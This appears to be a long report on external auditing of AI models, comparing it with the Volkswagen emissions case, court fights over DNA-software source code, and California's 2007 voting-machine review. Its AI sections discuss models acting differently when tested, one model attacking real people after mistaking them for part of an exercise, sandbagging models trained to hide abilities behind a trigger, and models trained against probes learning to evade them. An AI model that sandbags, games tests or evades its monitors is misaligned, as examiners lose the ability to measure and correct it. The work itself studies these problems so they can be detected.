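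If a language model behaves differently when tested, an auditor will not find a line of code responsible, as there was in Volkswagen's firmware. The code that runs the model does the same kind of arithmetic whether or not the prompt looks like a test, so any difference in behaviour comes from the weights. The developer cannot delete that behaviour the way a carmaker can delete a function, and would probably have to train the model further and then check whether the behaviour had really changed.

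A defeat device makes a car look cleaner in tests than it is, but AI models can behave worse in tests than in real work. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models working as agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests.

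Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results. But the results improved substantially when the researchers told it the test's real purpose and worsened substantially when they told it a wrong one. For instance, a model that wrongly guesses that a test measures persistence might ignore a warning it would respect in real work. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured.

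A Volkswagen that mistook ordinary driving for an emissions test only ran cleaner, but a model that mistakes a real situation for a test can be dangerous. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated.

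### What internal measurements can show

An examiner with access to a model's activations can look for signs of test awareness that don't appear in the model's output. A common method is to run the model on examples that look like tests and examples that look like ordinary use, then find a pattern in the activations that separates them. The examiner can then use a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a score, to measure that pattern in a new conversation.

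The examiner can also suppress the model's internal pattern for recognising a test and see how it behaves, which is a little like forcing a car into road mode during an emissions test. When Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. That suggests the good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, which ordinary queries could not have checked so directly.

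These measurements are weaker evidence than a variable in a car's firmware. The firmware's code determined what the variable meant, but an examiner has to infer what a probe detects from the examples used to build it. The probe may partly detect something else the test examples had in common, such as their formal style. Suppressing the pattern it detects may disturb other parts of the model, and a low probe score may only mean that the model represents the test in a way the examples didn't capture. A company disputing a finding could reasonably ask how often the same probe raised false alarms on harmless models.

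Apollo Research argues that signals in a model's activations are harder to suppress through training than signs in its output. That may well be right, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which training a model against internal detectors taught it to evade them. A developer that trains its model against a detector may make the detector useless for audits, so examiners have a good reason to keep some of their methods private.

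UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems. But it lists readable internals as one of the properties that future systems may lack. The experts also disagreed about whether bad behaviour in a staged scenario is meaningful evidence, so the value of behavioural tests is uncertain too.

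### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that a regulator or company can use to specify how much access an examiner should have. Each level combines access to the model, information about the model, and the time available.

The paper matches these to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This can mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but the Code doesn't specify what any of them involves.

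| Level | What the examiner receives | Matching standard in the Code | When the authors think it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access to some internals, such as the probability of each word; substantial information | The state of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
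| AL3 | White-box access, including activations, gradients and further training; comprehensive information | More innovative processes | A step change in capabilities, a release decision that depends on the results, or tools that protect the company's secrets during deep access |

The information given to examiners can include details of the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results. The time they get can range from none before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with excellent access, an examiner could spend most of a period that short getting the tools to work.

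The match with the Code is the authors' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Apollo Research already wants more access, close to AL3. It argues that state-of-the-art evaluation of risks such as deception and loss of control requires activations, the ability to train the model further, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also points out that, under the Code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate, and it wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access.

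Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from such a rule. But the principle is reasonable, because if a company relies on an internal measurement to show that its model is safe, an outsider who cannot repeat the measurement has to trust the company's result.

Even AL3 access to a finished model can come too late to catch a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. This argument supports the embedded evaluations that the European Commission is considering.

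### Looking for a hidden ability

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems but hides that ability in tests. Researchers call this sandbagging. The examiner gives the model 78 security challenges, and it solves 20.

With AL1 access, the examiner has established that the model can solve at least 20 of the 78 tasks. The 58 failures may be genuine. Different prompts might raise the score, and so might testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. If neither does, the examiner still can't tell whether the model is unable to solve the remaining tasks or only appears to be.

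Taylor and colleagues tested how convincing such an imitation can be. Their red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model in some or all tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers.

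The blue team had the weights but was not yet allowed to train the models, and it relied mainly on reading answers and trying different prompts. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and was confident that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for release.

With AL2 access, the examiner could compare the 20 solved challenges with the developer's own results. If the developer's staff had recorded 50, the examiner would need to explain the difference, much like the one between Volkswagen's road and laboratory emissions readings. Word probabilities might also show that the model had rated the correct answer highly before giving a wrong one. That check would probably have failed on Cedar, because the red team had trained it to copy the weaker model's probabilities as well as its words.

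If the developer also provided activations, the examiner could use probes. In the game, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

With AL3 access, the examiner can train the model on a correct solution to one challenge and then test it on the others. If its score jumps from 20 to 55, the model probably had most of that ability already, because a single example is unlikely to have taught it that much.

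The blue team got permission to do this in a second phase, with 80 more person-hours. After seeing how much Cedar improved from one demonstration, it raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Analysis after the game showed that one demonstration fully restored both sandbaggers' performance.

The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time before training any model on the security challenges, where the other sandbagger was deliberately underperforming. It also wrongly became less suspicious of that model. Training improved some benign models' scores too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

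That uncertainty matters little for a decision about release. A regulator needs to know the most a model can do when someone tries to draw out its abilities, and a short period of training can estimate that better than queries can. The uncertainty matters much more if the regulator wants to accuse the developer of concealment. The examiner would then need the training data and records, just as investigators needed Volkswagen's internal documents to prove intent.

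Even with AL3 access, an examiner cannot prove that a model hides nothing. Demonstrations of other kinds of task did not reveal the concealed abilities, so the examiner has to guess what the model might be hiding and find a correct example of it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning may be harder to unlock than the models in their study. Their game involved one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often any method would work.

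### The case for testing from the outside

Black-box testing is cheaper and safer than giving examiners access to a model's internals, because the company doesn't have to build a secure place for outsiders to inspect the model and the examiner never handles the weights. A regulator can also put the same questions to every provider's model and repeat them after an update. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access takes up staff time that companies may not have, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. They think safeguards from other industries can probably deal with both problems.

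Queries also measure a model's answers directly. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, the harm comes from the answer, whatever the model's activations look like. Internal measurements are useful to an examiner mainly when they help predict or explain such answers. In AuditBench, the most successful tools for uncovering hidden behaviour used only inputs and outputs, so an examiner with a limited budget might do better spending it on a wider range of queries than on probes.

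The main weakness of black-box testing is that the model may recognise the test. Examiners can make this less likely, as the EPA did when it stopped announcing every emissions test in advance. UK AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often there than in Petri, the open-source tool it was based on. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models and found no confirmed sabotage. That result is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have behaved the same way in real work.

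Disguising tests may not be enough for much longer, given the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2. A more direct check is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Anyone with the right equipment could make that comparison for cars on a public road, but the records of real use for AI models mostly belong to the provider and contain its customers' private data. An examiner who relies on black-box tests therefore still has good reason to demand some outside-the-box access, at least to a sample of those records with the personal details removed.

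## Answering a trade-secret claim: forensic software in criminal courts

When an examiner asks a company for its code or records, the company will often say they are trade secrets. American criminal courts have often dealt with this claim, because prosecutors use privately owned software to analyse DNA and defendants want to check it. Most judges have refused to make the companies disclose their code, but in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled the other way in the case of Corey Pickett.

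### What DNA software calculates

A forensic laboratory compares DNA at about twenty fixed locations on the chromosomes. At each location a person has two variants, one from each parent, and the laboratory records each variant as a number. If a bloodstain comes from one person, an analyst can compare the numbers by hand. But a swab from a gun may hold traces of several people, whose variants overlap. Some variants may not show up, and stray ones may appear.

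TrueAllele and its main competitor, STRmix, are programs for analyzing these difficult samples. They calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person did instead.

Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one location it shows variants 12, 14, 16 and 17, and the victim has 12 and 14. The other person must have 16 and 17, as the suspect does. If 10% of the variants in the population are 16 and 20% are 17, the probability that a random person has this pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The result at this location is certain if the suspect was the other contributor and has a 4% chance if a random person was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25. Ratios from independent locations multiply, so nine locations like this one give a combined ratio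 of about 3.8 trillion.

That is not the probability that the suspect is guilty. The ratio also gives no information about how the DNA got there.

With weak samples the answer depends on assumptions. Suppose a sample from one person shows only variant 16, and the suspect has 16 and 17. If the DNA is the suspect's, the 17 has gone missing. In a simple model, *d* is the chance that any one variant goes missing and *p* is the share of variant 16 in the population:

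```
probability if the suspect left it = (1 − d) × d
probability if a random person did = p² × (1 − d²) + 2p(1 − p) × (1 − d) × d
```

The second line covers two kinds of random person: one with two copies of 16, and one with a single copy and a missing other variant. With *p* and *d* both at 0.1, the ratio is 0.09 / 0.0261, or about 3.4, which mildly supports the prosecution. With *d* at 0.01, it is about 0.84, which slightly favours the suspect. Real programs use far more elaborate models. STRmix, for instance, generates millions of hypothetical profiles and evaluates how well each explains the evidence.

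A coding error can make the result wrong even if the genetics and the model are sound. Suppose three locations give ratios of 25, 25 and 0.2, which multiply to 125. A program that skips the third location reports 625. Nobody is likely to notice, because there is no correct figure to compare it with. A breath-test reading, by contrast, can be checked against a blood sample.

### Pickett's request for the code

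On the night of April 16, 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. According to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), ordinary analysis showed that Pickett was the main source of DNA in two samples from the mask.

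The samples from the guns were too poor for that method. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele, and the program identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on both the revolver and the mask. It found no match for Ferrara. The prosecution had strong evidence without TrueAllele, but the program supplied the DNA link to the gun.

No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so prosecutors had to show at a hearing that scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, the outside software it relied on, and records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. The defence's expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of STRmix and of New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool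 (FST).

Perlin said the code was a trade secret that competitors would find valuable, and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. He also thought the defence didn't need the code, because Cybergenetics had published its method, supplied more than thirty validation studies and publications, and let people test the program online.

The company did offer an inspection, on these terms:

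- The defence's expert would read the code at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video.
- The expert could not bring a phone or tablet, could take notes only by hand, and had to give the notes to Cybergenetics.
- Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product was excluded.
- A breach would bring an automatic fine of $1 million.

Adams objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in biology and statistics, and he doubted that any expert would accept the liability. In negotiations, the prosecution dropped the demand for the notes and offered its own office as the venue. But it kept the handwriting rule and the $1 million liability, even for a negligent breach, and it wanted the defence to buy $3 million of insurance.

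The defence proposed a court order instead. The defence's expert would work on a stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, with the necessary software, and could copy relevant lines into a report. The order would also exclude competitors, and a deliberate breach could bring civil and criminal penalties. The trial judge denied the defence's request for the code in June 2020, noting that its expert could view it at the prosecutor's office.

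### The appeals court's test

Under New Jersey law, the owner of a trade secret can refuse to disclose it unless that would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The owner must first show that the material is a trade secret, which Cybergenetics did. A defendant who still wants it must then show a specific need. The Appellate Division told trial judges to consider four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
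2. how precisely the request identifies the material;
3. whether a protective order or something similar can safeguard the company's property;
4. anything else particular to the case.

The court found a rational basis mainly because nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked whether the code did what the published method described. In 2016 the president's science advisers had called for such independent checks. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele and advised on the seventh. The court also relied on errors in other forensic programs, and overstated some of them.

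The second and third points were easier, because the defence had listed what it wanted in detail and courts in commercial lawsuits often require disclosure of source code under protective orders. A model order for patent cases in northern California contains no automatic fine. On the fourth point, the court noted that a likelihood ratio cannot be checked against a true value, which makes the code more important than it would be for a breath test.

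Not every defendant gets the code under this test. In 2020 the same court had set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind a bullet-comparison device, because the defendant had offered nothing concrete to show why he needed them.

On February 3, 2021, the court told the trial judge to compel disclosure under a protective order. The judge issued the order on March 1, according to *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of such disputes. Three days later, the state's Supreme Court paused the process so that prosecutors could ask to appeal, which they did on March 22. The list's entries for the case end there, without a completed review or a decision on whether TrueAllele was reliable enough for Pickett's trial.

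### Why other courts refused

By then eighteen courts had refused independent review of TrueAllele's code. The first appeals court to consider the program, in Pennsylvania in 2012, reasoned that scientists could validate it without the code, and that nobody could market it if it were free. The second reason is weak, because showing the code to one expert under a court order doesn't make the program free. As for the first, Perlin had co-written both of the validation studies that existed at the time.

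Later courts relied heavily on that decision, which is why New Jersey's judges called the line of cases a "house of cards". In Schwartz, the state's lawyers replied in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* that several of those courts had heard Adams make the same arguments in person and had rejected them. Nebraska's Supreme Court did so in 2019, noting that Perlin had no part in ten of the validation studies and holding that a program can be reliable without validation "from a software engineering perspective".

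The most important recent refusal came in March 2026 from the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA on it. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, wrote that the federal test concerns whether a method can be tested, and that the defence had plenty to test TrueAllele with: the algorithm, a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university, and a log of changes to the code. Cybergenetics had also run the case's data through programs from five other companies or groups, which gave similar ratios.

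That last check is good evidence that TrueAllele made no gross error in Anderson's case. A court probably learns more about the result from it than from a general reading of the code. Bove's suggestion that the defence could study the available code of the other programs is less convincing, because a bug in TrueAllele might not appear in any of them.

Bove took the question of fairness seriously but thought it should be handled under the rules on what prosecutors must disclose. Those rules mostly cover material that the prosecution team holds. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that even the government laboratories that use TrueAllele don't get its source code, so a defendant may be unable to obtain it under either set of rules.

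The case was also hard for the defence to win. According to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, Anderson's lawyers had conceded that TrueAllele was tested, peer reviewed and published.

Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele and nine appellate rulings that upheld its reliability. *Pickett* decided only who could see the code, so it isn't one of the nine.

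### What reviewers found

The best evidence for code review comes from FST, which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The office fought a subpoena for the code, but a federal judge ordered disclosure. Adams reviewed the code for the defence and found that it did not follow the method described in the validation studies. If certain frequencies at a DNA location added up to more than 0.97, the program dropped that location from the calculation without telling the user. This is the same kind of error as in the example above. The news organisation ProPublica later obtained a court order that made the code public.

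The effect of the error is less clear. Computer scientists who supported Pickett told the court that the hidden function tended to overstate guilt and that its discovery helped overturn a conviction. Schwartz cites a paper that calls the function "largely innocuous". The medical examiner's office said it replaced FST to keep up with FBI standards, and a state scientific committee found no significant malfunction. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the use of FST. But in 2022 New Jersey's appeals court reversed a man's convictions because prosecutors had not shown that scientists generally accepted the program, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The review did show that the program in use differed from the one the office had described, which is a serious fault even if few results changed.

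STRmix is a much weaker example, although the court in *Pickett* used it as a strong one. The court wrote that independent analysts had reviewed the code and found false results in sixty cases. *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett* (STRmix, 2021), a response from the program's developers, says that laboratory staff in Queensland, Australia, noticed the error while using the program. The laboratory reissued 24 statements before the cases came to court. Some of the likelihood ratios didn't change, because Australian laboratories cap the figure they report at 100 billion.

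At that time the developers had acknowledged fourteen coding errors. Users or staff noticed three because of odd results, and found the other eleven by calculating the program's intermediate results separately and comparing them. Outside reviewers had inspected the code three times and found none of the errors, though some were already present. This is good evidence against relying on code review alone. It also supports letting examiners see inside the running program, because finding the eleven errors required the intermediate results as well as the final ratio.

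In *State v. Chun*, decided in 2008, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered Draeger to disclose the source code of its breath-test device, the Alcotest 7110. One firm reviewed the code for the defendants and another for Draeger. The most important error in the code could produce a wrong result when the device had to take a third breath sample. The court found the Alcotest generally reliable, but ordered a software correction and a method for recalculating the affected results.

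Drivers in Minnesota sought the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a breath-alcohol tester made by CMI in Kentucky. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order for disclosure to one driver, who had filed a computer scientist's testimony and a report on New Jersey's machine. It denied disclosure to another, who had filed nothing to show why the code mattered. The state had sued CMI for access, and a settlement let defence experts inspect the code. One judge then heard the challenges from thousands of cases together and ruled in 2011 that the code's faults did not make the alcohol readings unreliable. He also ruled that when the machine reported that a driver had not given enough breath, prosecutors would need other evidence that the driver had failed to cooperate. The Supreme Court upheld his ruling in 2012.

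The experts who supported Pickett also told the court that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in a year. Those judges acted mainly because officials had calibrated or supervised the machines badly, so the figure doesn't support code review. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office accuses one of these experts, Mats Heimdahl, of misusing press reports in this way.

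TrueAllele's own code has had one well-documented outside review, which was inconclusive. A few weeks after *Pickett*, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania ordered Cybergenetics to disclose the code, which the company had refused to do even under conditions. EFF reported that the court put the defendant's rights above the company's interest in secrecy. *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022) describes what the defence's experts received. Matthews was one of them, so this is one side's account.

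One computer ran TrueAllele but did not show its internal workings. The other held the source code, with some files missing and the rest in a single folder without their original structure. This computer had the wrong operating system and no instructions for building the program. The experts could not build a working copy, follow Ellis's data through the code, or confirm that the code matched the running program. One of the prosecution's experts agreed that nobody could tell from this material which functions had processed the data. The court's order also covered all the outside software that TrueAllele relies on, but much of that was missing too.

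### Testing the argument for secrecy

The makers' case depends on the claim that disclosure destroys the software's value. It would if the code became public, but *Pickett* and *Ellis* concerned disclosure to a few people who could be punished for leaking it. The best counterexample is STRmix, whose developers offer the code to defence teams under a confidentiality agreement. The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office calls STRmix the predominant program of its kind in the United States and says 89 laboratory systems were using it by November 2024.

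Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022), in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, add that a rival would gain less from the code than one might expect. Laboratories mainly want software that courts will admit, and each favourable ruling makes the next one easier to get. A newcomer with a copy of the code would still lack TrueAllele's dozens of rulings. They also point out that the usual customers are laboratories and police, who are rewarded for solving crimes and only indirectly for avoiding mistakes. Secrecy therefore weakens one of the few pressures on a maker to avoid errors that favour the prosecution.

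Cybergenetics still has some reason to worry. A protective order can't make an expert forget a method, and the court in the FST case eventually let the public see the code, though that program belonged to a city, which had no sales to lose. Matthews rightly says of the restrictions in *Ellis* that the company never explained why letting experts build the program on a supervised computer was riskier than letting them read its code. A working copy would be worth more to a thief, but the experts weren't allowed to take one away.

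Makers and prosecutors also argue that validation studies are enough. They have a strong case on whether a program generally works. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program includes someone whose DNA isn't in the mixture, which no one could learn by reading the code. STRmix's developers say they have run more than nine billion such comparisons and published over 100 million.

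Some of the error rates deserve caution, however. A study of TrueAllele with Virginia's forensic laboratory found a false-positive rate of one in 20,000. For Anderson's result, the government's expert estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. Nobody has run anywhere near 146 trillion tests, so this figure has to come from a statistical model, and it can't rule out a rare bug that the model doesn't account for.

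Validation also covers only the versions and kinds of sample that someone has tested. According to Upturn, a group that supported Pickett, the version of TrueAllele used in his case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. The type of sample was the issue in a 2025 federal case in New York, where the judge excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* attributes the exclusion partly to gaps in what the laboratory could handle, which code review would not have fixed.

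Defendants sometimes overstate their case too. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a murder case, Adams and Heimdahl testified that STRmix could not be called reliable without a comprehensive review. Judge Lemieux (2025) noted that none of the defence's computer scientists had completed one for the hearing, and admitted the STRmix results. The access STRmix offers may be less generous than it sounds, since Schwartz describes its restrictions as similar to those Cybergenetics wanted. But experts who call a review essential should at least be able to show what prevented them from completing one.

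Perlin's last argument was that nobody could realistically read the code. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The arithmetic is right for one full-time reader, since the job would take 17,000 hours and a working year of 50 forty-hour weeks has 2,000.

The result depends almost entirely on the rate, which Perlin chose while arguing against disclosure. At 100 lines an hour, the same person would finish in about ten months. A reviewer with a specific question also doesn't need to read every line. If, hypothetically, 5% of the code handled Pickett's sample, the reviewer would have 8,500 lines to read, which would take about five months even at Perlin's pace.

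To find those lines, the reviewer would need to run the sample through the program with a debugger, a tool that follows the code step by step. Perlin's estimate therefore shows that a reviewer with a pen and no working program would probably make no progress. The Appellate Division drew the same conclusion and used his figure as a reason to reject the access he had offered.

The evidence from these cases favours testing the software first and examining its code second. A full answer needs both, because tests are better for detecting a fault, while access to the running code is better for finding out what caused it and whether it affected a particular defendant.

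### Proposed changes to the law

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025 and closed comments in February 2026. It can take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the judiciary and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress doesn't intervene.

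The rule would do little for a defendant like Pickett. Prosecutors normally present DNA software through an expert such as Perlin, so the existing standards already apply. The proposal also would not create a right to source code. It would matter more if a party offered an AI model's output without an expert, such as an automated comparison of two voices. Under the draft explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represented the people involved in the case well enough.

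Representative Mark Takano introduced versions of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law. Siems and colleagues explain that the 2021 version would have abolished the trade-secret privilege for relevant evidence in federal criminal cases and given defendants access to the source code of forensic software. It would also have created federal standards for testing such software.

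### How much of this applies to model weights

The claim that disclosure destroys value is stronger for AI weights than for the source code of DNA-analysis software. A competitor who stole TrueAllele's code would still need years of validation and court rulings to sell it, but someone who stole a leading model's weights could run the model almost at once and might use it to cause harm. This is a reason to control the inspection tightly, and above all to keep the weights from leaving the building, but not to refuse an inspection in which the examiner never takes a copy.

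The claim that validation is enough is weaker for AI. DNA software has one narrow task, and laboratories can test it on samples whose contributors they know. A general-purpose model has many uses, and for many of them nobody can prepare a set of correct answers. It may also recognise a test and behave differently, which DNA software doesn't tend to do. Even so, the STRmix record is a reason to doubt that inspecting a model's internals can replace large-scale testing.

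No one can read a model's weights the way they read source code. But even with source code, the experts in *Ellis* asked to run the program on the relevant data and watch what happened inside it, which is close to white-box access to an AI model. An examiner who receives weights without the software, settings and documentation needed to run them would be in much the same position as those experts with their folder of loose files.

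The legal reasoning in *Pickett* applies less well to AI audits. The court ordered disclosure because prosecutors wanted to use the program's output to convict someone, and a defendant has a constitutional right to challenge the evidence. That reasoning could help a defendant challenge evidence from an AI model, but it would not help a regulator that wants to know whether a chatbot is dangerous, because nobody's liberty depends on the answer in the same way. The regulator needs a power granted by legislation, such as the one in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act.

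A defendant's right to inspect source code is also narrower in practice. Prosecutors can usually avoid disclosing the code by withdrawing the evidence, and the software stays in use in other cases. Under the order that Pickett's lawyers proposed, their expert could have used the code only to prepare his defence. If the expert had found a serious error, the order would have barred the expert from sharing the details with the next defendant. A regulator that found the same error could require the company to fix it for everyone.

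## Finding qualified reviewers and running the review: voting machines

California's secretary of state decides which voting systems the state's counties may use. In 2007 the new secretary, Debra Bowen, used that authority to have 42 outside researchers examine three systems that federal testing laboratories had already passed. In about seven weeks, they found serious security flaws in all three. Bowen could then act on the findings for the whole state, which a court that orders disclosure to one defendant cannot do.

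### An approval the state could withdraw

No county in California may use a voting system without the secretary of state's approval. The secretary must review approved systems periodically and can withdraw approval from any that prove "defective, obsolete, or otherwise unacceptable". According to the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen’s Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007), state law and many of the suppliers' agreements let the state inspect a system at any time and charge the supplier for the inspection.

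Bowen could therefore demand source code without suspecting a company of anything or going to court. On March 26, 2007, she gave Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a large supplier, thirty days to deliver a working copy of a voting system, all its source code and a payment towards the review. If a supplier refused, she could start withdrawing approval immediately or let counties keep the system under expensive conditions, such as checking every electronic vote against a paper record by hand.

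A withdrawal could affect only elections at least six months away, and California's presidential primary was on February 5, 2008, so she had to decide by early August 2007.

Eight systems were due for review. Suppliers kept four of them out by saying that no county would use them after 2007, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. Their exclusion did little harm to future elections, but this review therefore did not examine software that had counted votes in past elections. Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia submitted one system each. ES&S delivered the eighth too late.

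The state estimated that the review would cost $1.8 million, about 0.4% of the $450 million that California had spent or set aside for new voting equipment. It planned to use $760,000 of federal election money, a figure that also appears in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Analysis of the 2007-08 Budget Bill*, and to get the rest from the suppliers and possibly further federal funds. A news story reprinted by kimalex (2007) reports that the manufacturers paid for the review, but the state had planned for them to pay only part of the cost.

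### How the teams worked

Bowen hired the University of California to run the review. David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supervised the teams that read source code and documents. Matt Bishop of UC Davis supervised the red teams, which carried out simulated attacks, and a team that checked whether people with disabilities could use the machines. Each system had its own source-code and document teams. One red team attacked Diebold's and Hart's systems and another attacked Sequoia's, while the accessibility team covered all three.

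The state recruited both voting-machine specialists and security experts who had never worked on voting. It wanted a fresh look, but the mix also helped protect the review against charges of bias, because some of the specialists were known critics. Dan Wallach, for example, who reviewed Hart's code, had co-written an earlier study that found Diebold's software far below minimal security standards.

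The source-code and red teams shared what they found. Suppose a reader of the code notices that a machine copies a candidate's name from a memory card without checking its length. A name that is too long will overwrite whatever the machine stores next to it. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker may be able to use it to run their own program. The red team can then put a name that is too long on a card, insert the card in a real machine and test whether the attack works.

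This took a lot of engineering. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008) report in *Are Your Votes Really Counted?* that nobody gave them what they needed to compile the firmware from its source. They adapted an open-source tool to read and rewrite chips soldered to the circuit boards, and put a debugger in an unused part of the machine's memory. They also wrote a program that inserted new functions into the compiled firmware. Lafon Ellis's experts later had the same problem compiling TrueAllele and did not solve it.

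The team reviewing Sequoia's source code had eight members and more than 800,000 lines to examine. It started on May 31, received the code on June 7 and had to finish by July 20. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) estimates that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour in ideal conditions, ten times the rate Mark Perlin assumed for TrueAllele. At that rate, the review would take 8,000 hours, or 25 forty-hour weeks for eight people working on nothing else. The team estimated over a year, presumably because few people can read code all day.

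The reviewers read only the parts of the code most likely to affect security, looking for evidence for or against the claim that the system was safe from tampering. Once they had strong evidence of one kind of weakness, they moved on, since an attacker with three ways to change a result is about as dangerous as one with thirty. This is a sensible way to spend six weeks, but it produces an incomplete list of flaws. It is also a poor way to find a feature that a dishonest programmer has deliberately hidden.

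Some material arrived too late to be of much use. Hoke and Kettyle (2007) report in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* that the technical documents they needed came on July 13, the day their evaluation was supposed to end. They had a week to go through almost 1,000 pages and write their report. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes Bishop's complaint that the red teams never received several security documents. Schneier thought it was lucky that the machines were bad enough for a rushed review to find anything, and warned that a supplier could learn to stall until time ran out.

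He was right about the danger. Serious flaws found in a short review are still good evidence, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, especially if the company controlled when the examiners got its material. An examiner should therefore count the review period from the day the full set of material arrives. Bowen could not do that because the election calendar fixed the end date.

### What the researchers found

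Sequoia had invented its own way of encrypting passwords. *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, a slide presentation by Wagner, gives the example of the password "sekret", which came out as "sekret" with a few letters added at the end. Anyone who saw the encrypted version could read the password. Sequoia had also built nearly all its secret encryption keys permanently into the software, apparently the same ones in every machine, so someone with access to a Sequoia machine in another state could extract the keys that protected elections in California.

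The red team used other flaws to build a working virus. An attacker would leave an infected USB stick among those in a county election office. When someone plugged it into the central computer, Windows would run the virus automatically. The virus would copy itself onto the cartridges that set up the voting machines, and from there onto the machines. On election day, an infected machine could record a different vote from the one shown on the voter's screen.

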